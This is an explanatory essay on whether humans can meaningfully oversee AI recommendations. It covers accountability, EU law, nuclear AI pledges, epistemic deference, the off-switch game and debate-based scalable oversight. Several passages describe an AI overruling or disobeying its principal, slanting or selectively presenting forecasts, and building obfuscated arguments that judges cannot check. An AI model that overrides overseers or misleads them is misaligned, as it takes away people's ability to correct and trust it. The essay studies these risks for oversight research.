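In the earlier model, refusing a good recommendation forgoes 1 and accepting a harmful one loses 50, so the ministry would want the official to refuse whenever the probability of harm is above about 2%. If superiors blame both mistakes equally, the official will refuse only when that probability is above 50%. If the official can halve the blame for a harmful approval by saying "the system recommended it", the threshold rises to 67%. In either case, an official who noticed a 20% risk of disaster would approve the recommendation to protect their career.

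Harsh punishment for approving a disaster can lead an official to refuse everything. If 10 in 1,000 recommendations are harmful, an official who cannot tell which ones would refuse them all once the blame for a harmful approval was more than 99 times the blame for a mistaken refusal. Accountability improves decisions only if the official has some ability to tell harmful recommendations from sound ones and the penalties roughly match the harm done by each kind of mistake.

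### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) adds a political objection. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. The policies nonetheless reassure the public, so they help governments adopt faulty or controversial systems without fixing them. They also shift responsibility from agencies and vendors to frontline staff.

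If this is right, an ineffective veto can be worse than none. In the version of the model where approving everything gives −10, a ministry that expected blanket approval would reject the system and stay at zero. If the presence of a reviewer reassures the ministry enough to adopt the system, but the reviewer refuses a random 5% of recommendations, it ends up at −9.5.

In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. Its existence could therefore have misled people about how much control it had. The Royal Statistical Society's offer to help review the algorithm met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

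But governments may adopt a bad system whether or not a human reviews its output, and then even poor review can help. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. Without any human involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them did not check, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not reply. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these accusations to be wrong, compared with 44% of the accusations that a human had reviewed.

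The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the reviewers may not account for the whole gap. Still, the figures suggest that human review spared many people a false accusation. They also support Green's view. After a class action, the state promised to involve a human in every finding of fraud, but a process with a 44% error rate should have raised doubts about using the software at all.

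### Holding the people who chose the system responsible

Green would move the main burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the task and produce evidence that people can carry out the oversight it proposes. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case. Crootof and colleagues similarly want regulators to address the whole system of humans and machines, including its design, training and working conditions, instead of just adding a person to it.

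This is the best reply to the crumple-zone problem, because the people who choose and test a system can find out things that the person approving a recommendation cannot. Suppose the minister adopted the forecasting system after trials on 40 past outbreaks. A parliamentary committee can ask whether any of the 40 involved a new strain, how often the forecasts failed, and why the ministry rejected a simpler model. These questions have answers even if nobody can explain the recommendation to cull a particular herd.

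Investigators did eventually follow this path after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. The pilots were blamed first, but investigations then found a design flaw in the automated flight-control software. Boeing had misled regulators about the software, so the training materials told pilots too little about it. The company had also considered and rejected a warning light that would have come on when the software failed to activate. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a fraud conspiracy charge.

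Responsibility can also be hard to assign higher up. The developer may blame the ministry's data, the ministry may blame the developer's tests, and both may be partly right. A legislature could settle who pays by making one of them liable without proof of fault. This would compensate the farmers and give the liable party a reason to test carefully, even if nobody worked out why the forecast failed. But it would not give the farmers the explanation that some of them wanted.

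The approver can still answer for a narrower task. Crootof and colleagues suggest that it may be legitimate to hold a person responsible for the final decision if they had the power, information, judgment and time to make it. An official who lacked the information and judgment to assess the forecast may still have had what they needed to hear the farmers' objections, pass on the vet's warning about mixed-up samples and check that the cull stayed within its legal limit. The ministry could define the signature as confirming those checks, but it would then have to name someone else to answer for the forecast.

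### What European law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for some contracts, for decisions authorised by law and for explicit consent. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the rule by having an employee simply click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

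The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency for information about her score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that its clients, such as banks, made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

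The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the bank would make the formal decision without knowing how the score worked, while the agency that knew would have no duty to explain it. The ruling broadly fits the economists' distinction between formal and real authority, and it places legal duties on the agency that calculates the score.

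The ruling makes reliance the test, which is related to understanding but not the same. A bank employee who ignored the score on every third application would rely on it less without knowing any more about credit risk. The EDPS similarly recommends that an organisation treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations, though it presents this as good practice, not as an interpretation of the law.

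Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring understanding. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand their relevant capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two such people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

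These duties concern the system more than the individual recommendation. An official could know that the forecasts are unreliable for new strains, read the output correctly and have a working stop button, and still be unable to tell whether ring vaccination is right this week. The Act also requires these duties only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

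The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet either. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains that a law adopted in 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, so developers had none for designing human oversight.

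### American weapons policy and the nuclear pledges

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that "appropriate" depends on the context and that judgment does not mean manual control. A ship's commander may exercise it by deciding when to switch on a defence against incoming missiles, even though nobody approves each shot. The department also wants trained operators to understand how the weapon works. By contrast, the official pledges on nuclear and military AI mostly require a person to be present without requiring that person to understand the system.

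| Statement | What it covers | What humans must do | Does it require understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions | Be "in the loop" | Not explicitly |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Keep control | Not explicitly, though "control" may imply some |
| Bessent on Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Military decisions involving AI, especially major operations | Be "involved" | No |

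The 2022 review has the widest scope on nuclear weapons. It promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using them. The word "informing" extends the promise to the preparation for that decision. If an AI system merged satellite and radar data into a single warning that no officer examined, this would arguably break the promise even if the president gave the order personally. But an officer who merely forwarded the warning might satisfy the promise, because the review does not specify what the human in the loop must know or check.

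Two years later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words, quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). China had previously resisted a public declaration, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes*. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the principle "a good place to start". He added that the agreement did not arise from fear that either country was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

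After President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader but looser understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). On a literal reading, the AI makes the decision and a human takes some part in it. A technician who carried out the system's order would be involved in the operation without having judged anything. Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which leaves open what counts as major.

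Bessent may have meant more than he said in the television interview. Xi's reported wording was different. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as saying that the countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". When Faisal wrote, two days after the summit, the two governments had released no joint statement or treaty on the AI understanding that could settle the matter. The declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI.

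Meanwhile, AI is doing more of the preparation for decisions. In March 2026, the head of US nuclear forces said that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission because they help to analyse and interpret vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quoted this remark in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), and warned that the speed of AI may endanger human oversight of both key decisions and the plans behind them. The association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Governments could, for example, promise to keep a sensor feed that no AI system filters, or to have officers examine the raw data before a warning reaches the president.

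European credit law is stricter than any of these pledges in one respect. If a bank draws strongly on a score, the Court of Justice treats the score as the decision, even though a human at the bank has the final say. A president with five minutes to respond to an AI system's warning would have little else to draw on. The warning would be the decision under the court's reasoning, yet the president's order would satisfy both the 2024 statement and Bessent's account of the 2026 talks.

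## The view that humans should defer to the better judge

The accountability view settles who answers for a decision but not how that person should decide. Advocates of deference think that someone who cannot evaluate a recommendation, and has good reason to believe the adviser judges better, should accept it. An official who follows this rule never vetoes such a recommendation, because each refusal would replace a better judgment with a worse one. Philosophers call this epistemic deference, which means believing something because a better-placed judge believes it, without weighing the reasons oneself.

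### Why nobody can check everything

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) pointed out that he held countless beliefs without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct. After a "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus", he doubted that he could ever follow the evidence for relativity. He still thought his belief was rational, because what he knew about physicists and their work gave him good reason to believe that they had good reasons for it.

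Hardwig argued that a layperson may raise objections to an expert's view, but only people with the expert's training can judge them. The layperson must therefore let those people dismiss an objection even if it still seems convincing. He thought that people who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Scientists also defer to each other. He described a particle physics article with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

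On this view, an official who refuses ring vaccination because the forecast seems wrong is like a patient who reads a little about an illness and then overrules the doctor. But a doctor's colleagues can test the diagnosis, and the chains of trust Hardwig describes end with somebody who has the evidence. If no human can evaluate the system's forecast, the chain ends with the system.

### Replacing one's own reasons

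Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law quoted in Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), argued that people who make up their own minds first and then give some extra weight to an authority's view would do better to follow the authority every time. They are wrong as rarely as the authority where they end up agreeing with it, but as often as before where they still disagree.

Suppose an AI system and a human official each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. If the system is right 90% of the time and the official 60%, with unrelated errors, they will disagree on about 42 questions, and the system will be right on 36 of those. An official who always defers to the system gets 90 right, while one who overrules it in a third of the disagreements, with no skill in choosing which, loses 12 right answers, gains 2 and ends up with 80.

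Baril's *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Linda Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, explains how Zagzebski applied Raz's account of political authority to belief. Her pre-emption thesis holds that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". The person still has those other reasons but stops weighing them, just as a driver stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the law against being in a hurry. Even a thermometer can be an authority in this sense. Zagzebski still requires people to judge conscientiously, before deferring, that believing the authority will serve them better than working things out alone.

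Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one otherwise. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People try to guess the exceptions and choose green only about 75% of the time, so they are right about 62.5% of the time.

### Lackey's objections

Lackey thinks that pre-emption leaves people no way to notice a bad authority. In her example, a believer trusts a pastor on moral matters, and the pastor says that women are morally inferior to men. The claim is outrageous given what the believer knows about men and women, but under pre-emption they must set that knowledge aside. Zagzebski replies that an outrageous claim can end someone's authority. If a doctor prescribed 4,000 pills an hour, the patient would trust their own belief about pills over the doctor's. Lackey answers that a patient who compares the prescription with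 what they already know is weighing evidence after all.

She also worries about people who abandon an authority after years of deference. They had no reason to collect other evidence or listen to opposing views, so they have little to fall back on. A ministry that discovered a serious fault in its forecasting system after deferring to it for a decade would have the same problem.

According to Lackey, Raz's argument does not even show that people should always follow an authority, because they could do better by following it except when they know it is wrong. In the example above, suppose the official overrules the system only on the four of the 42 disagreements where they feel surest. If the official is right on three of the four, the total rises from 90 to 92. If the official is right on only one, it falls to 88. Hardly anyone would tell people to follow an authority they know is wrong,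 so the dispute is over how often people who feel sure are right, which will differ between subjects.

Lackey would treat experts as advisers and weigh their testimony with all the other evidence, as jurors do with expert witnesses. She thinks laypeople can often tell who explains a matter well even when they cannot tell who is right. Christoph Jäger criticises the pre-emption thesis in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). He defines an authority as someone able and prepared to help a person reach their own goals in a subject, a definition Lange finds promising in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025). If the goal is to understand epidemics, a verdict without an explanation is little help, and the authority has to act more like a teacher.

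These alternatives are less reassuring when the adviser is a language model. A clear explanation is some evidence that a human expert knows the subject, but a language model can write a clear defence of a bad plan. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "Epistemia" for plausible language taking the place of evaluation. It may also be impossible to explain the system's reasons both faithfully and simply enough for the official to follow.

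### AlphaGo's move 37

*Preemptive Authority* describes a widely shared intuition that an expert who says something obviously false gives people an excellent reason to doubt the expert. But acting on that intuition can mean refusing excellent advice. In the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, professional Go players first took the program's move 37 for a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play gave a person about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing that move, and AlphaGo won the game. A professional with a veto over its moves would probably have refused this one and played something weaker.

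In the fourth game, AlphaGo failed to anticipate Lee's move 78 and replied with several moves that looked wrong, as its strange move in the second game had. This time the moves were bad, and AlphaGo lost. A professional with a veto could have helped by refusing them, but only by distinguishing them from the earlier move. Since AlphaGo won four of the five games, a professional who could not do this would have done well to refuse nothing.

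### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Philosophers disagree about whether this applies to machines. Lange thinks that some AI systems are epistemic authorities because they are demonstrably more reliable than people in their domain, whether or not they have beliefs. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Mizrahi argues that language models cannot be epistemic authorities if nobody can hold them accountable.

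Much of this dispute is about what the word "authority" means. A patient can sensibly rely on a thermometer, which has no expertise and cannot be held accountable, so the official's decision depends more on whether the system is reliable than on whether it counts as an authority. Mizrahi's point does matter in practice, because human experts who mislead people risk their careers and so have a reason to be careful.

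Lange accepts that AI systems can be authorities but rejects full pre-emption. He thinks the old objections become stronger with AI. Systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn a user, and users may assume that such a successful system has already considered whatever they know. He proposes that people defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question falls outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
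- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This gives a deferential official a reason to keep the veto. The vet's report of mixed-up samples, for example, falls under the fourth exception, and the official can act on it without understanding the epidemic model. Lange suggests users can also give the system the new information and ask again. That may be better than refusing immediately, since the mix-up might not matter. The first exception is harder to apply, because an outbreak of a new strain may look ordinary to the official. Lange thinks few current systems meet his conditions for deference, although some narrow medical imaging tools come close.

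### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Before deferring, a person needs some reason to think the adviser is reliable. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between two rival experts. All five are harder to use when the adviser is better than any human.

| Evidence | How a novice can use it | Difficulty with a superhuman adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | See which expert can answer the other's objections | Humans may be unable to raise the right objections |
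| Agreement of other experts | Count those who reached the view independently | Similar models may make the same mistakes |
| Appraisal by third parties | Check credentials and reputation | No human examiner is better qualified |
| Interests and biases | Look for reasons to mislead | What training has taught a system to pursue is hard to observe |
| Past track record | Compare earlier predictions with what happened | Rare events provide few cases |

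Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from a debate without following the technical claims. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never replies, the first probably knows more. He warns against judging by quick and smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. A language model can easily produce polished answers, and an official with only one adviser has no rival expert to challenge those answers.

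Agreement counts only to the extent that the experts are independent. A guru's thousand devoted followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion, because they would repeat it whether or not it was true. When a second adviser agrees with the first, the odds that they are right increase by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{second agrees}\mid\text{first is right})}{P(\text{second agrees}\mid\text{first is wrong})}.$$

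Suppose the official starts at even odds on whether ring vaccination is the best option, and a system that is right 90% of the time recommends it. The official should then be 90% confident. If an equally accurate second system with unrelated errors agrees, that should rise to almost 99%. If the second system just copies the first, confidence should stay at 90%. If it agrees with 95% of the first system's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, confidence should rise only to about 92%. Models trained on much the same data may well be closer to this last case than to full independence.

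Degrees and professional licences are a form of third-party appraisal, since examiners award them after judging that a candidate has mastered the subject. People can test an AI system on questions with known answers, but they cannot mark its answers to questions beyond human ability. If another AI system marks those answers, the same doubts apply to that system. Hardwig similarly argued that a patient who checks a doctor by asking other doctors is still relying on experts, and on more of them than before.

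Financial interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The official can find out whether the system's developer also sells cattle vaccine, but will find it much harder to discover whether training has made the system tend to recommend whatever officials like to approve.

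Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Similarly, the official can compare last year's forecasts with last year's infections.

Judging a system by its track record works well for common events but much less well for the rare disasters that are the main reason to want a veto. Suppose the system has handled 40 outbreaks without a serious error. A system that made a serious error in 7% of outbreaks would still have a clean record about one time in 18. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, the ministry would need about 3,000 outbreaks without a serious error, and they would have to resemble the next one.

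### The off-switch game

Computer scientists have also asked when a machine should let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it. The machine is trying to benefit the human but is unsure whether the action would do so.

To see how this works, let the action be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average. Now suppose the machine asks a human who judges correctly with probability $q$. The human approves a good action with probability $q$ and a bad one with probability $1-q$, so asking is worth

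$$0.6\times 10q-0.4\times 10(1-q)=10q-4.$$

The value exceeds 2 only if $q$ exceeds 0.6. A human who is always right raises it to 6, and one who tosses a coin lowers it to 1.

The more accurate the machine is, the more accurate the human must be for asking the human to help. When good and bad outcomes are equally large and the machine has a 99% chance of being right, the human must be right more than 99% of the time. This strongly favours deference for ordinary decisions, but unequal stakes change the result. If a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 500, acting at once is worth 4.9 on average, and asking is worth more if the human is right at least 67% of the time.

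Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a machine of this kind never gains by disabling its off switch if the human always judges correctly. When the human makes mistakes, the value of asking the human depends on how unsure the machine is and how badly the human judges. For example, they argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of machine beliefs and human errors.

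The official is in some ways in a worse position than the human in the game, who chooses according to how good the action would really be for them. The official may know exactly what the ministry wants and still have a low $q$, because they cannot foresee the plan's effects. The machine's estimate may be wrong too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine will be difficult to correct because, by its own estimate, asking has little value.

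### When a machine should obey

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a machine that receives a series of orders from a human who sometimes gives the wrong one. The machine can obey each order, or it can use all the orders so far to estimate what the human wants and do what best fits that estimate. They proved that the best machine that acts on its estimate does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and that blind obedience is best only if the human never errs. The more erratic the human, the more the machine eventually gains by disobeying, though it learns more slowly because erratic orders are poorer evidence of what the human wants.

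The proof supports deference to the machine, but it assumes that the machine has a correct model of what the human might care about. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a machine whose model left out some of what mattered disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always followed orders. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model was much safer, because the machine became more obedient but could still do better than one that always followed orders.

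Suppose the forecasting system's model of what the ministry wants includes limiting infections and costs but not keeping small farms in business. The official keeps refusing culls that would bankrupt those farms. The system would treat these refusals as mistakes, although they are the only sign of what its model lacks. If the system could overrule the official, it would order the culls that the official was right to refuse.

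Milli and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. The machine obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulations, and checks for each order whether its model allows any set of wishes that would make that order the best choice. If it often finds none, the model is probably missing something and the machine should keep obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when the model was missing considerations and did not worsen them in the long run when it wasn't. They conclude that machines should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

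### Competence and aims

A good track record in forecasting shows that an adviser is competent, but not that the adviser's recommendations serve the ministry's aims. Hardwig recognised this problem with human experts and allowed a layperson to refuse deference if the expert had a stake in the outcome, was lying, or was covering for colleagues. He thought such suspicions mattered more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself. Lackey later raised another objection to pre-emption in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*.

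Zagzebski also thinks that people need to trust an authority's sincerity as well as its accuracy. As Baril explains, Zagzebski thinks this trust is usually justified because each of us naturally tells the truth unless we have a special reason not to, and other people are basically like us. That is a much weaker reason to trust an AI system, which came to produce its statements in a very different way. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* notes that testimony, as philosophers usually define it, requires an intention to communicate, which present-day systems probably lack.

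The formal models do not solve this problem either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the machine is trying to benefit the human, and the model in which a machine learns from orders makes the same assumption. The problem does not arise for Move 37 because the rules of Go define winning, whereas no such rules define success in controlling cattle disease. A spectator who knew that AlphaGo was good at winning had no need to ask what else it might be pursuing.

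Two systems might have equally good records over 40 outbreaks, although one weighs infections against farmers' livelihoods and the other only minimises infections. They will recommend the same thing as long as the best way to stop the disease also spares most farms. If the quickest way to end infections in the 41st outbreak is to cull every herd in the region, the second system will recommend the cull. Greater skill would make it better at finding such plans.

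The agriculture official could defer to the system about facts but not about aims, accepting its forecasts but deciding personally how many bankruptcies to tolerate to prevent 50 infections. Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear weapons, takes a similar position in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He expects AI to be "hugely beneficial" to early warning, but thinks a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, because it would cross a barrier that has held since 1945.

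This reduces how much the official has to take on trust, but the forecasts must still be honest and reasonably complete. A system with different aims could influence the choice by slanting its forecasts, or by choosing which true ones to present, as the prosecutor did with the judge. Since the ministry sees the results only of the option it carries out, the official may never find out that the system exaggerated how badly the alternatives would go.

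## The view that assistance can make approval informed

The official has to choose between deference and guesswork only if they cannot evaluate the recommendation. Researchers on scalable oversight hope to make evaluation possible by having AI systems do most of the checking, leaving the human only questions small enough to answer. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, says the goal is that whenever people rely on an answer, a human has "fully understood why that answer is correct" and used the model only as a tool to get there. An official with that kind of help could recognize and refuse bad plans, so the veto would improve outcomes again.

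### Whether checking is easier than producing

This view depends on recommendations being easier to check than to produce. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computers need to solve problems, makes this idea precise. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

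John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people conclude too much from this. NP by definition includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the theory implies that checking is easier than producing only for those problems. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a counterexample. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that differing views about how easy checking is explain much of the difference between his outlook and that of Paul Christiano, a pioneer of scalable oversight. If checking is generally easy, people can delegate work to AI and reject what is bad.

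One reader replied that nobody has to accept a program whose behaviour is unclear, because they can ask for a simpler one. An official can similarly demand evidence that makes a plan easier to check. For example, finding out whether 8,051 is the product of two primes takes some work, but anyone told to try 83 × 97 can confirm it quickly. However, the official must then refuse good plans that come without such evidence.

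Wentworth answered that an adviser might search for plans that fool the checker. In his view, reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. His critic accepted that a hidden flaw can be very hard to find, but argued that it is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. A security hole in a program may go unnoticed for years, but whoever finds it can prove it exists by breaking in. This argument is convincing for software but less so for policy, because a ministry often cannot demonstrate a plan's flaw without carrying out the plan.

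### Critics and amplification

If people can easily confirm flaws, a second AI system could look for them. The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes this case in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People miss many of the bugs in a large program, but they can much more easily judge whether a bug a model points out is real. In the agriculture official's case, the second system might report that the forecast counts one infected farm twice, and a clerk could check the records.

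When a critic reports no flaws, the result is harder to interpret, because the plan may have none or the critic may have missed them. Fixing every reported flaw does not prove that the plan is safe, because that would require ruling out everything else that could go wrong.

Amplification, described in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), instead breaks a question into parts that a person can handle. An official who cannot answer "Should we vaccinate?" may still be able to list smaller questions, such as how many doses there are and how many cattle a vet can treat in a day. An AI system answers these, and the official combines the answers. Developers then train the system to give the combined answer directly, so the official can use the improved system for the parts of a harder question. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Beth Barnes explained that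 the first model imitates a person doing small tasks and the second imitates a person who can hand tasks to the first. After many rounds, the model should be able to do what a large organisation of such people could.

This only works if somebody thinks of the right questions. If nobody asks whether the vaccine has expired, the answers to the other questions will not reveal that it has. Debate gives an opponent a reason to raise the matter.

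### A debate about ring vaccination

Suppose one AI system defends ring vaccination and another attacks it. Both can be copies of the same model, because training rewards each copy only for winning the debate and so gives them opposite goals. The official has no way to judge the first system's claim that vaccination will leave fewer farms infected by the end of the quarter than a ban on moving cattle would.

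The first system supports the claim with three smaller ones: the vaccine works against this strain, vets can finish the ring in nine days, and the disease will take at least 12 days to cross it. The opponent may attack any of these and chooses the second. The first system replies that the ministry has enough vets and has 60,000 doses for the ring's 52,000 cattle. The opponent accepts the number of vets but objects that 25,000 of the doses expired in March. The first system answers that the manufacturer has extended the expiry date for that batch. The opponent replies that the extension covers a different batch.

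The dispute is now about whether the batch number on some boxes appears on the manufacturer's list. The official asks someone at the depot to read out the number, then phones the manufacturer to check it. This takes ten minutes and requires no knowledge of epidemiology.

The opponent loses if the number is on the list. Otherwise, the ministry has only 35,000 usable doses, so the vets cannot finish the ring in time and the case for vaccination fails. The official has not checked whether the vaccine works or how fast the disease spreads, but the opponent could have attacked either claim and would have won if it had been false. If the opponent wants to win, it probably argued about the doses because it had no better objection.

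An opponent can save the official a great deal of work. Suppose the full case rests on 1,000 factual claims, one of which is false and invalidates the whole case. An official who checked one claim at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false one, while a competent opponent would lead the official straight to it. But this works only if the opponent can find the false claim, the smaller claims add up to the larger one, and the official judges the final claim correctly. Irving and colleagues' central assumption is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

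The official must also let the debate finish. Someone who stopped after hearing that the doses had expired would miss the extension. Irving and colleagues would therefore end a debate only when one side gives up because it does not expect to change the judge's mind again.

"AI Safety via Debate" proposes debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. Humans would judge debates during training, and afterwards the system could answer questions without a debate. If the training worked, the official would have good reason to trust the answer but would still not have evaluated it. Debate can directly inform the veto only if the ministry holds one about the actual recommendation.

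### What the theory of debate proves

Irving and colleagues worked out how much a limited judge could learn from debates between perfect players. They replaced the human with a reliable algorithm $H$ that can do only a reasonable amount of computation. Alone, $H$ can answer questions in P. If one system proposes a solution and $H$ checks it, they can answer questions in NP. With one proposal $x$ and one objection $y$ to a question $q$, the proposer wins if

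$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

which means that some proposal satisfies the judge whatever the objection. Each further reply adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of replies can grow with the size of the question, debate can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose a system states how many prime numbers there are below one million. The judge asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range and checks that they add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and the opponent points to it. The first system then splits that half, and so on. After 20 halvings only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can therefore catch a false total with some addition and one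 small test, even if they could never have counted all 78,498 primes.

The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never gets the final step wrong. The judge must also be able to trust what the debaters reveal, since debating how a coin landed is useless if the judge never sees the coin. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and themselves doubt several of its assumptions. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute.

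### Flaws that neither side can find

Two years later, tests with human debaters and judges exposed a more basic problem. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how they first dealt with several ordinary tricks. For instance, dishonest debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano countered this with cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy does not know where the debate went next. If a system claimed that the vaccine would arrive "in time", its copy would have to name a date.

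They had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a few fatal errors that neither debater can locate, even though both know the conclusion is wrong. Suppose a dishonest system claims that a 617-digit number is prime. A quick test proves that it is not, but finding its factors is extremely hard. The system argues that the number has no factor below some value and none above it. The honest opponent knows that one of these claims is false but cannot say which without knowing roughly where a factor lies. The system can keep dividing the range, and almost every piece the judge examines will contain no factor, just as the system claimed.

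Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest side could explain why factoring is so hard. But they constructed similar arguments for all the physics questions they studied. A debater can build one by repeatedly choosing supporting claims that sound reasonable and have about an even chance of being false if the answer is wrong. After ten such claims, the debater very likely has some false ones to build on, without knowing which ones are false.

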